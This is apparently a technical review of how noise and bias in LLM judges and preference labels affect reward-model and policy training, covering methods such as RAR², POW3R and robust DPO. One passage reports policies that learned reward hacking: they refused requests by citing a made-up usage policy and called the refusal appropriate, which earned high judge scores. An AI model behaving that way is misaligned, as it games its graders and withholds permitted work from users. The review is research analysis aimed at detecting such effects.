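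The signal-to-noise ratio also can't detect a bias that every call to the judge shares. To prevent one such bias, Chen and colleagues made some of their DPO pairs without using answers from models in the judge's own family, so that the judge couldn't favour them. Other biases have to be found by comparing the judge's scores with those of experts. On a legal question-answering benchmark, a judge that gave one overall score correlated with four legal experts at only .35, while one that separately checked the answer's claims and its coverage of required points reached .78. Either kind of judge could give highly repeatable scores, so the ratio can't replace this comparison.

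Setting the judge's temperature to zero can make the screen useless, because a judge that repeats its scores exactly has an infinite signal-to-noise ratio whenever the answers get different scores. Comparisons between settings are therefore fair only at the same temperature.

Pooling across prompts can hide noisy groups. Suppose the judge noise has a variance of 1 on every prompt, while the quality of the answers has a variance of 10 on two prompts out of ten and 0 on the other eight. The average signal variance is 2, which gives a reasonable SNR of 1.4, but in 80% of the groups the advantages are pure noise. Calculating the signal separately for different kinds of prompt would show the problem, although each estimate would be less precise.

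Finally, some judge calls fail during training because of timeouts or overloaded servers. Chen and colleagues replace each missing score with the group's mean for that reward. If they omitted the score instead, that answer's reward would average fewer terms than the others in its group, and the comparison would partly reflect which calls had failed. Filling in the mean makes the group look less varied than it is, which can inflate the other answers' advantages, so they give a group less influence the more scores they had to fill in.

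### A minimum score gap for DPO pairs

Before reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues trained the larger model with DPO on individual steps of a research task, with a simpler safeguard against judge noise. Several open-weight models continued from the same point in the task, either summarizing retrieved documents or writing the final report. A judge scored each version's factuality as the average over its claims, with 1 for a supported claim, 0.5 for a partly supported one and 0 for an unsupported one. The highest-scoring version became the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring one the rejected answer. Chen and colleagues dropped pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.10, because the judge's variability could make the preference ambiguous.

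In one pair they kept, two summaries of an English court document scored .94 and .71. The lower-scoring summary claimed that courts allow certain lay helpers to speak only in "exceptional circumstances", a condition the document doesn't contain, and cited a case the document doesn't mention.

Most pairs were closer than that. Among the summary pairs that remained, the median gap was 0.14, so about half had gaps between 0.10 and 0.14. For a summary with ten claims, changing one verdict from unsupported to supported moves the score by 0.10. One mistake by the judge can therefore be enough to move a ten-claim summary over the threshold, while a summary with 40 claims would need four mistakes.

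The gap between the highest and lowest scores is less informative than it looks, because picking the extremes favours versions on which the judge happened to err in opposite directions. Suppose five versions are equally factual and the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.05. The gap will average about 0.12, and roughly 60% of such groups will pass the rule through noise alone. With a standard deviation of 0.02, fewer than 1% will pass. The right minimum gap therefore depends on the judge's noise and the number of versions, but Chen and colleagues don't compare their cutoff with a measured noise level.

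Like the swap filter, the rule discards close pairs that the model might learn from. The preference part of the DPO loss doesn't depend on the size of the gap, so among the pairs the rule keeps, one with a gap of 0.11 gets the same label as one with a gap of 0.50.

Chen and colleagues applied the rule only where they had a factuality score. For planning and searching, they had no reliable automatic measure of quality and didn't ask a judge for one. They either preferred the version from whichever model had done better on their research benchmark or used a program to prefer a version that called a search tool over one that answered without searching.

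A developer who does rely on scores could make the minimum gap more trustworthy by scoring the two selected versions again and applying the cutoff to the new scores. Chance errors in the first round would then no longer inflate the gap, and rescoring requires only two more evaluations per pair.

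## Training on stable judgments: two experiments

Chen and colleagues screened out noisy judges before training but didn't report how a policy trained without the screen would have performed. Two studies from autumn 2026 trained policies to measure the effects of steps like this. *RAR²*, by Tencent's Hunyuan team and three universities, drops the grading criteria that a judge applies too inconsistently. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, keep every criterion and change the form of the judge's verdict.

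Both studies use checklist rewards of the kind described in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). Each prompt has its own list of weighted criteria, which range from essential facts and safety checks to optional points of style. A judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share:

reward = Σ(weight × verdict) / Σ(positive weights)

The verdict is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Criteria that describe mistakes can have negative weights.

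In GRPO, a criterion affects training only if its verdicts differ among the answers to one prompt, because a reward added equally to every answer cancels out. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, found that about half of all criteria had no effect on a policy at the start of training. Of the criteria, 17–26% were met by every answer and another 20–33% by none. Criteria with high weights had the same problem. Their method, POW3R, therefore gives more weight to criteria on which the answers' verdicts differ. But verdicts also differ when the judge is guessing. If the judge decides a criterion by coin toss, about half the answers pass. That is the largest variance a yes-or-no verdict can have, so POW3R would tend to give the criterion extra weight.

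### How RAR² selects criteria

*RAR²* uses repeated verdicts to tell real differences from guesses. The policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, and the judge checks each answer against each criterion K = 5 times, which gives 80 verdicts per criterion. The method then fits a Beta-Binomial model to each criterion separately. Each answer has its own probability q of passing, and its number of passes n follows from q:

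q ~ Beta(μκ, (1 − μ)κ), with κ = 1/φ − 1

n ~ Binomial(K, q)

Here μ is the average pass rate, and φ, the reliability of a single verdict, is the correlation between two verdicts on the same answer. ρ_K is the reliability of the mean of K verdicts, calculated from φ with the Spearman-Brown formula.

The method keeps a criterion if, given the 80 verdicts, the probability that ρ_K is at least one-half is .55 or more. For the criteria it keeps, stable differences between answers probably make up at least half the variance of the mean verdicts.

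For example, if half the answers pass all five times and half never pass, all the variance between them is stable. If the numbers of passes are spread fairly evenly from 0 to 5, a simple variance calculation puts the stable share at about .65. If nearly all the answers pass two or three times out of five, they differ no more than coin tosses would, and the estimate is zero.

With five calls, ρ_K reaches the required one-half when φ is 1/6, so a criterion can meet the requirement even if five-sixths of the variance in its single verdicts is noise. The requirement doesn't depend on the pass rate μ, so a criterion that detects a rare mistake is not at a disadvantage, provided the judge detects the mistake consistently.

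The model also uses a Beta(1, 4) prior for φ, which favours low values. Before the judge has given any verdicts, the probability that φ exceeds 1/6 is (5/6)⁴ = .48, so a criterion needs only a little evidence in its favour to reach a cutoff of .55.

Several safeguards keep criteria that the cutoff would otherwise remove:

- The method always keeps criteria with a weight of 8 or more, positive or negative.
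- It keeps a criterion if the verdicts contain too little information, for example because every answer passed every time.
- It keeps the whole checklist if fewer than three answers have a complete set of valid verdicts when the time limit for judging runs out.
- It restores the whole checklist if the cutoff would remove every criterion with a positive weight.

All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same selected criteria, so their rewards remain comparable. These criteria keep their relative weights, and the final test uses the full checklist.

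Protecting heavily weighted criteria is sensible, because otherwise the policy would get no reward for an important safety check whenever the judge was unsure about it. But these criteria also affect the reward most, so if the judge applies them inconsistently, the method keeps some of the most damaging noise.

### Gains over ungated rewards

The Tencent team trained two Qwen3 policies, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, using gpt-oss-120b as the judge. The team tested both policies on HealthBench (medical conversations), PRBench (finance and law), and a benchmark covering five professional fields. The table gives average percentage scores over five test sets. The ARL method trains on one type of criterion at a time.

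| Reward | 4B policy | 30B policy |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria, five calls averaged | 30.62 | 43.85 |
| ARL | 31.30 | 44.56 |
| POW3R | 32.10 | 45.61 |
| *RAR²* | 33.71 | 47.51 |

The gains over the ungated reward are 3.09 and 3.66 points. Because the ungated reward also averages five calls, the gains come from removing criteria, not from the extra calls. *RAR²* scored highest on all five test sets for both policies. But more than half of the 4B policy's 3.90-point gain on the Chinese part of the third benchmark came from natural science, where its score rose by 10.6 points on about 20 questions.

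Using more than five calls brought almost no benefit. Going from five to seven changed the scores by at most 0.54 points and lowered them in three of four settings. Because the calls ran in parallel, the gate added less than 3% to training time compared with ungated rewards. However, the judge ran on 16 GPUs, twice as many as the 4B policy used for training.

The cutoff mattered more than the number of calls:

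| Cutoff | Criteria removed, HealthBench | Score, HealthBench | Score, PRBench (easier part) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0% | 46.23 | 39.56 |
| .40 | 1.6% | 46.71 | 40.12 |
| .55 | not stated | 49.71 | 43.01 |
| .70 | 25.8% | 44.62 | 39.54 |

A cutoff of .40 is below the prior probability of .48, so it removes a criterion only if the verdicts are clear evidence against it. A cutoff of .70 removes criteria that are probably useful when 80 verdicts aren't enough to establish this with enough confidence. It did worse than no gate on all five test sets, although the difference on PRBench was tiny. A developer who copied the method with a different judge or number of answers might need a different cutoff, and a wrong choice could worsen results by more than the gate improves them.

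### Is it the gate or just fewer criteria?

Removing criteria could help for reasons unrelated to reliability, so the team also tried removing the same proportion at random. This lowered scores on all five test sets, by 0.7 to 6.4 points compared with keeping every criterion. But the comparison was harsh, because the team fixed the random selection before training. The policy was therefore never rewarded for meeting the removed criteria, although the final test counted them.

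Random removal does much less harm if the selection keeps changing. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed about 30% or 50% of the criteria at random, drawing a new selection at every training step, and the policies' full-checklist reward in training fell by at most 0.6 points. A fairer comparison, using a changing selection, would probably have put random removal close to the ungated reward, so the gate's advantage is nearer to 3 points than to its larger lead over fixed random removal.

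A simpler version of the gate offers better evidence that reliability is what matters. It replaces the Beta-Binomial model with a direct variance estimate and keeps a criterion if the estimated stable share is at least one-half. This version beat the ungated reward by 1.7 to 3.4 points. The full model added another 0.2 to 1.1 points, mainly because direct variance estimates from 16 answers are imprecise and often zero.

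The gate doesn't remove every unstable criterion. The team called a criterion unstable if the judge's verdicts conflicted on more than about a quarter of the answers, and more than 40% of the criteria on HealthBench were unstable during training. Even the cutoff of .70 removed only 26%. Many unstable criteria stay because the differences between answers are large enough to detect despite the noise.

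Experts also compared the two 4B policies directly, without knowing which answer came from which policy:

| Benchmark | *RAR²* preferred | Tie | Ungated preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 72 | 19 | 9 |
| PRBench | 79 | 3 | 18 |

The experts' preference is the strongest evidence for the method, because gpt-oss-120b supplied both the training rewards and the test scores. If the policy had only learned to get high scores from that judge, the experts would have had no reason to prefer its answers. Their preference is also much more one-sided than one would expect from a 3.5-point difference in scores, so the answers may differ in ways the checklists only partly capture.

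Another comparison with experts is harder to interpret. The team reports that the gate raised agreement between the judge's decisions and expert labels on PRBench from 72.2% to 95.9%. Without the gate, 27.8% of the verdicts were wrong. The gate dropped about 15% of the verdicts and, as described, didn't change the others. Even if every dropped verdict had been wrong, about 13% of all verdicts would still be wrong, but the team reports 1.8%. The labelling may explain part of the difference, since the experts could choose only "pass" or "fail" for the ungated reward but could also choose "drop" for *RAR²*.

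### A more repeatable judge can be less accurate

The team also tested how much stability depends on the judge. Three newer models each graded the same 100 PRBench answers four times. The scores are percentages of the available points.

| Judge | Answers with the same score in all four runs | Average standard deviation across runs | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 1.45 | 26.91 |
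| Claude Opus 5 | 62% | 3.06 | 29.24 |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 40% | 5.42 | 30.36 |

Even GPT-6 Astra changed its score on 24% of the answers. The table doesn't give the judges' reliability, which also depends on how much the answers differ.

The most repeatable judge did not agree best with experts. In a separate sample from PRBench, Claude Opus 5 matched the expert label on 82.9% of ungated verdicts and GPT-6 Astra on 81.6%. Changing how a single judge produced its verdicts affected agreement much more. Greedy decoding made gpt-oss-120b's verdicts more stable, but its agreement with experts was more than 15% lower than when its verdicts were sampled at high reasoning effort.

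If the greedy judge also reasoned less, that would explain some of the loss. Haldar and Hockenmaier found much smaller losses from greedy decoding, at most 0.7 points compared with an average sampled run. But greedy decoding would weaken the gate even if accuracy didn't fall, because the gate would have almost nothing to remove if the judge repeated its verdicts exactly.

In training, *RAR²* had its largest advantage over POW3R when the judge used low reasoning effort, with relative gains of 6.7% on HealthBench and 12.2% on PRBench. This would make sense if a weaker judge produces more unstable verdicts for the gate to remove.

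### Changing the form of the verdict

Zhang and colleagues trained two small policies, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, on medical and scientific questions. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B or the stronger gpt-oss-20b, and gpt-oss-120b graded the final answers. In the standard format, the judge made a separate call for each criterion and wrote a critique followed by a true-or-false verdict. Each change of format gave 16 comparisons, covering both policies, both judges and two test sets per subject.

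| Format | Final test scores | Agreement between repeated calls |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 10 | Higher than true/false in 10 of 16 | Higher than true/false in 7 of 8 |
| Verdict without critique | Best of three critique formats in 3 of 16 | Highest of the three |
| Verdict, then critique | Best of the three in 12 of 16 | Lower than without critique |
| All criteria in one call | Higher than separate calls in 6 of 16 | Lower than separate calls in 7 of 8 |

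Winning 10 of 16 comparisons is weak evidence for ratings, since coin tosses would do at least as well 23% of the time. But the results differed by judge. Ratings won seven of eight comparisons when gpt-oss-20b was the judge, by an average of 1.1 points over all eight, and only three of eight when Qwen2.5-3B was.

Zhang and colleagues compared gpt-oss-20b's verdicts with gold labels from three stronger models and found that it was less accurate with ratings in all four settings, so greater accuracy can't explain the gains with this judge. Ratings did help both judges separate answers, reducing the share of answer pairs with identical rewards. A rating can give partial credit to an answer that almost meets a criterion, whereas a true-or-false verdict treats that answer the same as one that ignores the criterion.

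Ratings scored higher on repeatability partly because of how Zhang and colleagues measured it. Two opposite true-or-false verdicts count as no agreement, while ratings of 5 and 6 count as 90% agreement. If an answer half meets a criterion, a judge that gives true or false at random agrees with itself 50% of the time. A judge that gives a 4, 5 or 6 at random has 91% agreement, although its ratings are no more useful for comparing this answer with another borderline one. The accuracy measure gives partial credit in the same way.

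### Critiques before and after the verdict

Writing the verdict first helped mainly with the weaker judge. With Qwen2.5-3B, a verdict followed by a critique gave the best score in all eight comparisons, including one tie. With gpt-oss-20b, this order was best in only four. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate critique and then give a verdict to match it.

That could explain why the verdict should come before the critique, but not why asking for a critique after the verdict works better than asking for none. A language model writes from left to right, so text after the verdict can't change it. Any difference between the two formats can only come from the instructions. Perhaps telling the judge that it will have to justify its verdict improves the verdict, though another judge might respond differently.

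A test with a 7-billion-parameter policy and a judge of the same size gave a less clear result. Putting the verdict first raised three of four scores by only 0.1 to 0.9 points compared with the standard format, and lowered the fourth by 3.5. Ratings did better in three of four comparisons.

### Judging the whole checklist at once

Judging all criteria in one call saves a lot of computation, because a ten-item checklist takes one call instead of ten. But it lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It also made Qwen2.5-3B more lenient, especially on criteria early in the list or in the middle.

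The smaller judge also became worse at separating answers when it judged the whole checklist at once instead of one criterion at a time. On the 1.7B policy's science answers, the share of groups in which all eight answers got the same reward rose from 2.6% to 33.8%. The policy's scores on the two science tests fell by 1.1 and 2.2 points. With gpt-oss-20b, that share rose only from 4.3% to 7.6%, and the science scores hardly changed.

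A developer could use some of the saved calls to judge the checklist several times with the criteria in different orders, which would average out the effect of each criterion's position. Neither experiment tested this.

### Stability helps when answers differ

The two studies seem to disagree about stability because they measure different things. Zhang and colleagues measured how often repeated verdicts on the same answer agree, and a judge can do well on that measure without telling any answers apart. *RAR²* compares the noise in repeated verdicts with the differences between answers.

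In an invented example with two criteria, every answer has a 95% chance of passing the first. On the second, half the answers have a 90% chance of passing and half have a 10% chance.

| | Every answer 95% | Half 90%, half 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two calls | 90.5% | 82% |
| Variance due to stable differences | 0 | .16 |
| Noise in one verdict | .048 | .09 |
| Reliability of the mean of five verdicts | 0 | .90 |

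The criterion with more agreement is useless for training because any difference between its verdicts on the two kinds of answers is noise, while the criterion with less agreement ranks them correctly almost every time. A developer should therefore calculate reliability across several answers to the same prompt instead of relying on agreement between repeated calls.

Razin and colleagues, who proved that closely spaced rewards slow learning, also showed that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to an eighth would therefore double the minimum time. In their experiments, a less accurate reward sometimes trained a policy better than the true reward, because it spread the scores of the policy's answers further apart. The proof concerns rewards that haven't been standardized within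 groups, so it doesn't directly apply to GRPO.

However, the number of ties alone doesn't predict the outcome. With the 1.7B policy and gpt-oss-20b on medical questions, all eight answers got the same reward in 38.8% of groups early in training when the format was verdict-only, compared with 8.4% when a critique followed the verdict. Yet the final scores on the two tests were almost the same, at 26.2% and 32.3% without a critique and 26.1% and 32.5% with one. When Qwen2.5-3B judged medical answers, putting the verdict before the critique led to more ties than putting it after, but also to better policies.

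One possible explanation is that noise also breaks ties. If a judge samples a different critique each time and bases its verdict on that critique, equally good answers will sometimes get different rewards, which makes the reward look more informative than it is. Zhang and colleagues could test this by calculating the stable share of the variance for each format, if their repeated calls cover several answers to the same question.

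The results for POW3R also suggest that differences between verdicts are a useful but incomplete guide. Tyagi and colleagues found that POW3R beat other ways of combining the same verdicts in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same level in 2.5 to 4 times fewer training steps. In the Tencent experiments, it did better than the ungated reward but worse than *RAR²*, which also checks whether the differences repeat.

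A developer can also weight criteria instead of simply keeping or dropping each one. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) treats the pattern of verdicts as evidence about an answer's overall quality and gives more weight to criteria that reveal more about that quality. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, this method scored 1.7 points higher on average than ordinary GRPO. It came within 0.1 points of GRPO while judging only half the criteria. The method assumes that all the criteria on a checklist reflect one underlying quality, which may not hold if, for example, the more accurate answers are also harder to read.

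### How far the test scores can be trusted

The same model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the final policies in both experiments, and policies can learn to deceive it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies with smaller judges that had learned from gpt-oss-120b. Policies trained with judges that reasoned before scoring learned to refuse the request, claim that it broke a made-up usage policy, and add a note calling the refusal appropriate. gpt-oss-120b gave these answers high scores. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred one such policy's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

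The blind comparison with experts makes such a trick very unlikely for the 4B policy in *RAR²*. Zhang and colleagues report no human comparison of their policies, so part of the difference between formats could come from how well policies trained with each format learn to satisfy model graders.

A milder form of the problem is harder to rule out. In the dropout study, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on medical checklists and tested it on a different medical benchmark. Both the training judge and a stronger judge graded the answers. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. POW3R did worse than the ordinary checklist reward, averaging 27.0% late in training compared with 28.2%. Yang and colleagues suggest that favouring criteria on which answers differ puts extra pressure on the criteria the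 policy is learning to exploit.

*RAR²* could have the same weakness. If the judge consistently accepts a superficial trick as meeting a criterion, and only some of the answers use the trick, the criterion is both stable and good at separating answers, so the gate keeps it. Testing the method on unfamiliar benchmarks with a stronger grader would show whether this happens. In the dropout study, changing the random selection of criteria at each step slowed the decline, and a developer could combine this with the reliability gate.

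The policies were also small by current standards. The gate raised the 30B policy's score by slightly more points than the 4B policy's, but by a smaller percentage of the ungated score (8% compared with 10%). Two sizes aren't enough to predict what the gate would do for a much larger model, whose answers to a prompt might differ in subtler ways that are harder for the judge to grade consistently.

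## Deliberately flipped labels and what training tolerates

To test directly how many wrong labels a policy can tolerate, some researchers swap the preferred and rejected answers in a chosen share of a preference dataset's pairs, then train on the result. *RAR²* and the study of verdict formats compared whole judging methods, so neither measures this tolerance.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, did this with two standard datasets. In Anthropic's HH, people compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and in UltraFeedback, a language model provided the labels. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 pairs from each dataset, and GPT-4o-mini compared the trained model's answers with reference answers. The table gives win rates in percent for ordinary DPO and for two losses designed to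 withstand wrong labels.

| Added flips | HH: DPO | HH: robust DPO | HH: sigmoid loss | UltraFeedback: DPO | UltraFeedback: robust DPO | UltraFeedback: sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.5 | 84.4 | 85.8 | 60.3 | 60.4 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 81.8 | 81.6 | 84.4 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 63.5 |
| 30% | 81.5 | 81.0 | 83.9 | 57.0 | 56.6 | 62.8 |
| 40% | 79.6 | 79.7 | 82.1 | 55.5 | 55.2 | 60.7 |

DPO lost less than five points on either dataset with 40% of the labels reversed. This small drop may overstate DPO's tolerance, because the results don't include the model before preference training. That model had already learned to follow instructions and imitate the preferred answers, so it may have won most of these comparisons without DPO. If it had won 78% on HH, for example, the fall from 84.5% to 79.6% would mean that flipping labels had removed three-quarters of DPO's benefit.

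### Why random flips mostly weaken the signal

Suppose 90% of correct labels on one kind of pair would favour A. Flipping a random 20% of the labels lowers A's share to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%. In general, a flip rate of e multiplies the distance from an even split by 1 − 2e. The majority still favours the correct answer as long as e is below one-half, so a reward model trained on unlimited data would still rank the answers correctly.

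With limited data, a weaker majority is harder to distinguish from chance. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives an error bound under which labels flipped at rate e require about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs as clean labels.

| Flip rate | Signal left | Pairs needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | .80 | 1.6 |
| 20% | .60 | 2.8 |
| 30% | .40 | 6.3 |
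| 40% | .20 | 25 |

How much label noise a model tolerates also depends on how easily it can tell good answers from bad ones. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish statements that express a given trait from those that don't. Accuracy held up until the flip rate was high when the two kinds of statement were far apart in the model's internal representation, but soon began to fall almost linearly when they were closer together. This suggests that training on similar answers from one policy will tolerate fewer wrong labels than training on obviously good and bad ones.

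### Correcting for a known flip rate

Robust DPO uses the flip rate to correct the loss. Let L(label) be the ordinary DPO loss for the label as recorded, and L(reverse) the loss for the opposite label. The corrected loss is

robust loss = [(1 − e)·L(label) − e·L(reverse)] / (1 − 2e)

To see why this works, let L₊ be the loss with the true label and L₋ the loss with the wrong one. The recorded label is right with probability 1 − e, which gives a numerator of (1 − e)L₊ − eL₋. It is wrong with probability e, which gives (1 − e)L₋ − eL₊. When the two are averaged, weighted by their probabilities, the L₋ terms cancel and (1 − 2e)L₊ remains. The subtraction therefore removes the bias, and dividing by 1 − 2e only rescales the result to the loss that clean labels would have given.

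Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs, with 40% of the labels flipped. The model reached an average sentiment score of 0.99, the same as with DPO on clean labels, compared with 0.88 with DPO on the flipped labels. But in tests by Nishimori and colleagues, robust DPO did no better than DPO, even though they gave it the true rate of added flips.

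The tasks differ a lot. Positive sentiment is a single, easily recognised quality, and Chowdhury and colleagues had removed pairs with similar scores. The correction also has a weakness that could matter more on harder tasks. It is exact only on average, and only for a policy that doesn't depend on which labels were flipped, but a trained policy can memorise individual labels. Ordinary DPO gives a pair less weight in training once the policy agrees with its label. Robust DPO adds e/(1 − 2e) to the weight of every pair, where e is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 40% this adds 2, whereas the ordinary weight never exceeds 1. The loss therefore keeps falling as the policy becomes more confident in any recorded label, including a wrong one.

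The sigmoid loss can be used without knowing the flip rate. It replaces −log σ(z) with σ(−z), where z is the reward gap in favour of the recorded winner. The losses for a label and its reverse add up to 1, so randomly flipping a fraction e of the labels changes the expected loss from L to (1 − 2e)L + e, which has its minimum in the same place. A label that strongly contradicts the policy also has little effect on the update. This loss beat DPO at every flip rate, but it was already 3 points ahead on UltraFeedback before any flips, so tolerance of the added errors explains only part of its lead.

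### Reward margin and accuracy

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, studied the reward model instead of the policy. Wu trained reward models based on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2 billion) on 160,800 HH pairs, with up to half the labels swapped. The reward margin is the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, measured on test pairs with their original labels. According to a fitted curve, the margin halved at 16.3% swapped labels for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. But DeBERTa's accuracy, the share of test pairs it ranked correctly, fell by only 0.9 points at 10% swaps, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%.

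Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher score, so it doesn't measure whether the gap between the scores has shrunk. A good reward model should show some shrinkage when trained on flipped labels. If people prefer A 90% of the time, the correct gap is 2.20. With 20% of labels flipped, the labels split 74 to 26, and the gap that fits them is 1.05.

A smaller margin does no harm by itself if a developer only uses the ranking or trains with the usual form of GRPO, which rescales the scores. But it matters when the penalty for drifting from the reference model is fixed, because halving the rewards has the same effect as doubling the penalty. A smaller margin also leaves less room for the reward model's errors, which may not shrink with the true gaps.

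Accuracy also doesn't show changes that offset each other. With 10% of the labels swapped, DeBERTa ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the model trained without swaps. Its accuracy fell by 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Retraining on the same labels would probably have changed some rankings too.

The test labels also contain errors, which makes any fall in accuracy look smaller. If 25% of them are wrong at random, a true fall of 9 points is measured as 4.5 points.

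As more labels were swapped, the scores followed length more closely. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward was .16 without swaps and .29 with 30% swaps. At 50%, where the labels contain no information, the ordinary correlation was .15 but the rank correlation was .39. Random labels can't teach a preference for length, so this tendency must come from the network itself or from chance in training. It affects the scores more when there is less real signal to outweigh it.

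Wu also tested how well the reward models select answers. Gemma-3n-E4B wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, each reward model picked the answer it scored highest, and the reward model trained without swaps served as the gold standard. Picking with that unswapped model improved the gold score by .335 over random choice. The improvement shrank as the share of swaps rose and was about zero at 50%. The .335 is probably too high, since the gold standard came from the same data and training method as the model it was grading. Every reward model's own scores rose as it chose from more answers, even those of the model trained on 50% swaps. This rise is no evidence of better answers, because the highest of 64 scores is always at least as high as the highest of the first eight.

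### A replaced label is not a flipped label

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, used labels with seven levels, from "significantly worse" through a tie to "significantly better". They replaced a share of the labels with random levels and trained a Llama-3.1-8B reward model on the altered set.

| Labels replaced | Accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy on RM-Bench |
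|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

These percentages are less impressive than they seem, because a replaced label isn't always wrong. Of the seven levels, three favour each answer and one is a tie, so a random replacement favours the better answer three times in seven, while a flipped label always favours the worse one. Replacing a share r of the labels multiplies the signal by 1 − r, and flipping a share e multiplies it by 1 − 2e. Replacing half the labels therefore weakens the signal about as much as flipping a quarter of them.

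Shifting labels by one level did little harm. Even when every label moved one step up or down, RewardBench accuracy was 84.6%. A simple explanation is that a one-step shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but can never reverse it. Afsharrad and colleagues instead call the shifts systematic noise and suggest that their model's adjustable thresholds absorb it, but the direction of each shift was random, so there was hardly any systematic error to absorb.

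### Errors that follow a feature

The results are very different when the errors have something in common. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, trained Pythia-2.8B on HH with two kinds of flips, random ones and ones that depended on the answers' lengths and created a bias towards shorter answers. They measured how often the trained policy assigned the higher implicit reward to the preferred answer in a test pair.

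| Method and flips | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| DPO, by length | 63.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| Dr. DPO, random | 66.2 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 58.8 |
| Dr. DPO, by length | 66.2 | 62.1 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 44.9 |
| GAPO, random | 66.8 | 65.6 | 64.9 | 62.8 | 59.8 |
| GAPO, by length | 66.8 | 63.3 | 58.3 | 56.6 | 52.0 |

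Flipping 10% of the labels at random lowered DPO's score by one point, while flipping 10% by length lowered it by 11.6 points, to barely above chance. DPO did slightly better with 20% of labels flipped than with 10%, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference between the two kinds of flips is large.

More data doesn't help with length-based errors. Suppose length is irrelevant to quality, so the longer answer wins half of 10,000 pairs. If 1,000 labels are flipped at random, about 500 change in each direction, and the longer answer still wins about 50%. If all 1,000 flips come from pairs that the longer answer had won, its share falls to 40%, and a reward model that can detect length will learn a reward gap of 0.41 in favour of shorter answers. With a million pairs and the same flip rate, the chance imbalance from random flips becomes negligible, but the share after length-based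 flips is still 40%.

Even a weak bias can affect the policy. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives the example of a bias that moves a preference from 50% to 53%. The fitted reward gap is then only 0.12, but optimization can make the bias more visible in the policy's answers.

Dr. DPO, designed for noisy labels, fell below 50% when labels were flipped by length, possibly because a method that discounts unusual labels will discount the correct ones once the errors form the clearer pattern. GAPO, the method that Cho and colleagues propose, nudges the policy in the direction that most reduces the average preference gap in a batch, then gives less weight to pairs whose gaps shrink most. With 20% random flips, flipped labels made up 30.1% of the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights and 16.9% of the fifth with the highest. The weights helped identify flipped labels, but most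 pairs in the lowest fifth had correct labels. GAPO did no better than DPO when 40% of labels were flipped by length.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reached a similar conclusion from 58 studies of faulty rewards, many of them in mathematics and coding. Random errors mostly slow learning, although they can lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed. Errors that the policy can learn to trigger can ruin training even if they are rare at first, because the policy produces the answers that trigger them more and more often.

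### Which judge errors act like random flips

The same weakness in a judge can produce either kind of error, depending on how the developer collects the labels.

| Source | Acts mostly as random noise when | Acts as a consistent preference when |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated calls | Each label comes from a separate sampled call | Not applicable |
| Answer order | A coin flip sets the order | One model's answers always come first |
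| Wording | Wordings vary and favour different features | One wording favours a feature throughout |
| Judge | Judges vary and have different biases | One judge labels everything, or all judges share a bias |

Nishimori and colleagues consider labels that are wrong more often when the better answer is in one position than in the other. They prove that if the answer order is random, the expected loss is the same as if labels were flipped at random at the average error rate. A judge's average bias towards the first answer then acts like random flipping.

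They apply the same reasoning to an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers over GPT-3.5's, but it fails in that case. Suppose GPT-4's answers are better in 70% of pairs, and the annotator wrongly chooses GPT-4 in 40% of the others. The labels then favour GPT-4 in 82% of pairs. Random flips at the same overall error rate, 12%, would have lowered its share from 70% to 65%. The annotator's errors therefore strengthen a preference for GPT-4's style that random errors would have weakened.

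Varying the wording or the judge doesn't remove a preference that most of the wordings or judges share.

### Injected flips and real mistakes

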